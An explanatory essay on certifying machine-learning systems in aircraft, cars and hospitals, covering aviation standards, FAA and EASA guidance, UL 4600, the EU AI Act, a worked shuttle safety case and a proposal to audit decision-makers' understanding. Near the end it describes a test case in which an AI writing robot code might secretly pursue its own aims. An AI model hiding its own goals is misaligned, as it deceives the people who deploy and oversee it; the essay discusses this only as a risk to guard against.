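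Tracing has limits too, because code can match a mistaken requirement, as it did in the Mars Polar Lander. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to one faulty sensor on each plane. The software had done what its requirements specified. Giving up tracing would therefore mean losing a useful check, but one that cannot guarantee safety.

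### What aviation regulators propose instead

Engineers from industry and government have been writing a joint American and European standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, explains that developers would treat a trained network and the software that prepares its data as one component. They would set requirements for the component's performance and data without tracing them to individual weights. Much of the scrutiny would move from the design to the examples, including who chose them, who labelled them and whether they cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

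The first edition is deliberately limited to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into use, and to functions no more critical than assurance level C. Aviation has five such levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Level C is for "major" failures, which might reduce safety margins or overload the crew but would not normally kill anyone. The standard would therefore exclude functions at levels A and B, where people most want to know whether they can rely on a network.

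The number of test hours needed supports this caution. Regulators generally want a major failure to happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/λ rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support such a claim, and a large test programme might achieve that. The target for catastrophic failures, less than one in a billion hours, is still far beyond what testing can demonstrate.

Progress has been slow. The first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The committee plans to cover other methods in a second edition, including reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

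The FAA wants to start with experimental aircraft and small drones, where failures do the least harm, and move to more critical functions as experience grows. Meanwhile, it agrees on methods with each company, project by project. It separates "learned" systems, whose weights are frozen before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in flight and which it regards as a subject for research. Each new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance again. The FAA also avoids speaking of trust in AI because it holds that responsibility belongs to the designer and that treating software like a person blurs that responsibility.

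The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing more general rules. EASA (2026) describes detailed specifications it proposed in November 2025 and a June 2026 draft of the third edition of its guidance. Under its framework, the agency asks for evidence that a system works within declared operating conditions, that the data represent those conditions, and that people can realistically oversee the system. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Users and authorities should get an explanation that suits the situation, which is a much weaker demand than a full account of the network's internal parts. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

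### Cars and the EU's AI Act

American car makers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve driverless software before it goes on the road. Under UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, developers of driverless vehicles write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes that developers must consider, but doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests. After release, developers must keep measuring whether the claims in the safety case remain true. A company that claimed its cars stop for school buses, for example, would have to count how often they don't. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but much depends on how willing the assessor is to reject a weak argument.

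The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, arrange human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act itself lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The act affects cars and aircraft indirectly, because the EU has to take the act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those industries. EASA made its 2025 proposal in response to this.

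The act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. Like the American rules for medical devices, it doesn't require anyone to explain what the network's units do.

### A short safety case

Most of these approaches need somebody to combine different kinds of evidence into one argument. Suppose a hospital wants a driverless shuttle to carry visitors along a fenced path at no more than 10 km/h. The developer claims that it is acceptably safe there by day in dry weather, and supports this with four smaller claims:

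1. The shuttle stops within one metre once the brakes are applied. The evidence is a series of brake tests with a full load.
2. The network misses fewer than one person in 1,000. The evidence is 3,000 independent encounters without a miss.
3. If the network does miss someone, a laser scanner stops the shuttle before it touches them. The evidence is a proof that the scanner's program brakes for any object within three metres, plus tests of the scanner itself.
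4. The shuttle runs only in the stated conditions. The evidence is a locked gate, a rain sensor and a daily check by staff.

The argument is that these claims are enough because the shuttle can hit a person only if the brakes fail, if it leaves its permitted conditions, or if the network and the scanner both miss the same person.

A reviewer then looks for a situation in which the argument fails. A visitor who has fallen may be lying below the laser's beam, and the network may have seen very few pictures of people on the ground. Both channels would then miss the same person, so the developer can't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both fail. The developer could lower the beam and repeat the tests, or state the remaining doubt and argue that it is small. The reviewer found this weakness without an explanation of how the network recognises people, but had to understand the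 path, the visitors and the scanner.

Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee careful thinking. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had prepared a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the document was full of errors and that a careful one would have exposed the fire hazard. The people responsible had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for decades.

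### Testing what the decision-maker understands

AI systems can now produce a safety case that reads well even if nobody in the company understands it. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that understanding should be something an auditor can examine. They focus mainly on the most capable general-purpose models, which companies release under great time pressure, but say the problem affects any safety-critical system.

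They propose two documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, justifies why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It has to show that the safety argument is coherent, rests on evidence, and either agrees with what outsiders know or explains why it doesn't. It also lists the argument's simplifications and defends each as "true enough" for the decision. One simplification in the shuttle's case is that the 3,000 encounters were independent. That might be true enough if they involved different people on different days, but not if the same ten employees walked past 300 times each.

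The second document is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. They must understand the decision itself, how the company has framed it, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. For each, they give evidence that they can explain it, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The shuttle's manager might have to predict what would happen if gardeners planted a hedge beside the path, or say what evidence would make her stop the service. She would also have to record what she doesn't understand and whether it matters. "I don't know how the network recognises people" could be an acceptable entry if the scanner and the tests covered that gap.

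Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two cases. In the first, an invented company makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI system to write some of the robots' code. The danger is that this system might secretly pursue its own aims. The second case is the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where the stakes and the uncertainty are both far greater. Looking for gaps in understanding led the team to change the decision, the system and the safety argument as they went along. They also found that a company buying a general-purpose model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which developers do not currently make available.

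This is weak evidence so far. The method's designers ran the trial themselves, working through the cases on paper. They devised tests for decision-makers but have not yet given them to anyone, so they can't tell whether the tests separate people who understand a system from people who have memorised its documents. Companies might also coach their managers to pass. No single person can grasp everything about a complicated system, so the manager will have to rely on specialists for parts of the argument, which the method allows if she can justify relying on them.
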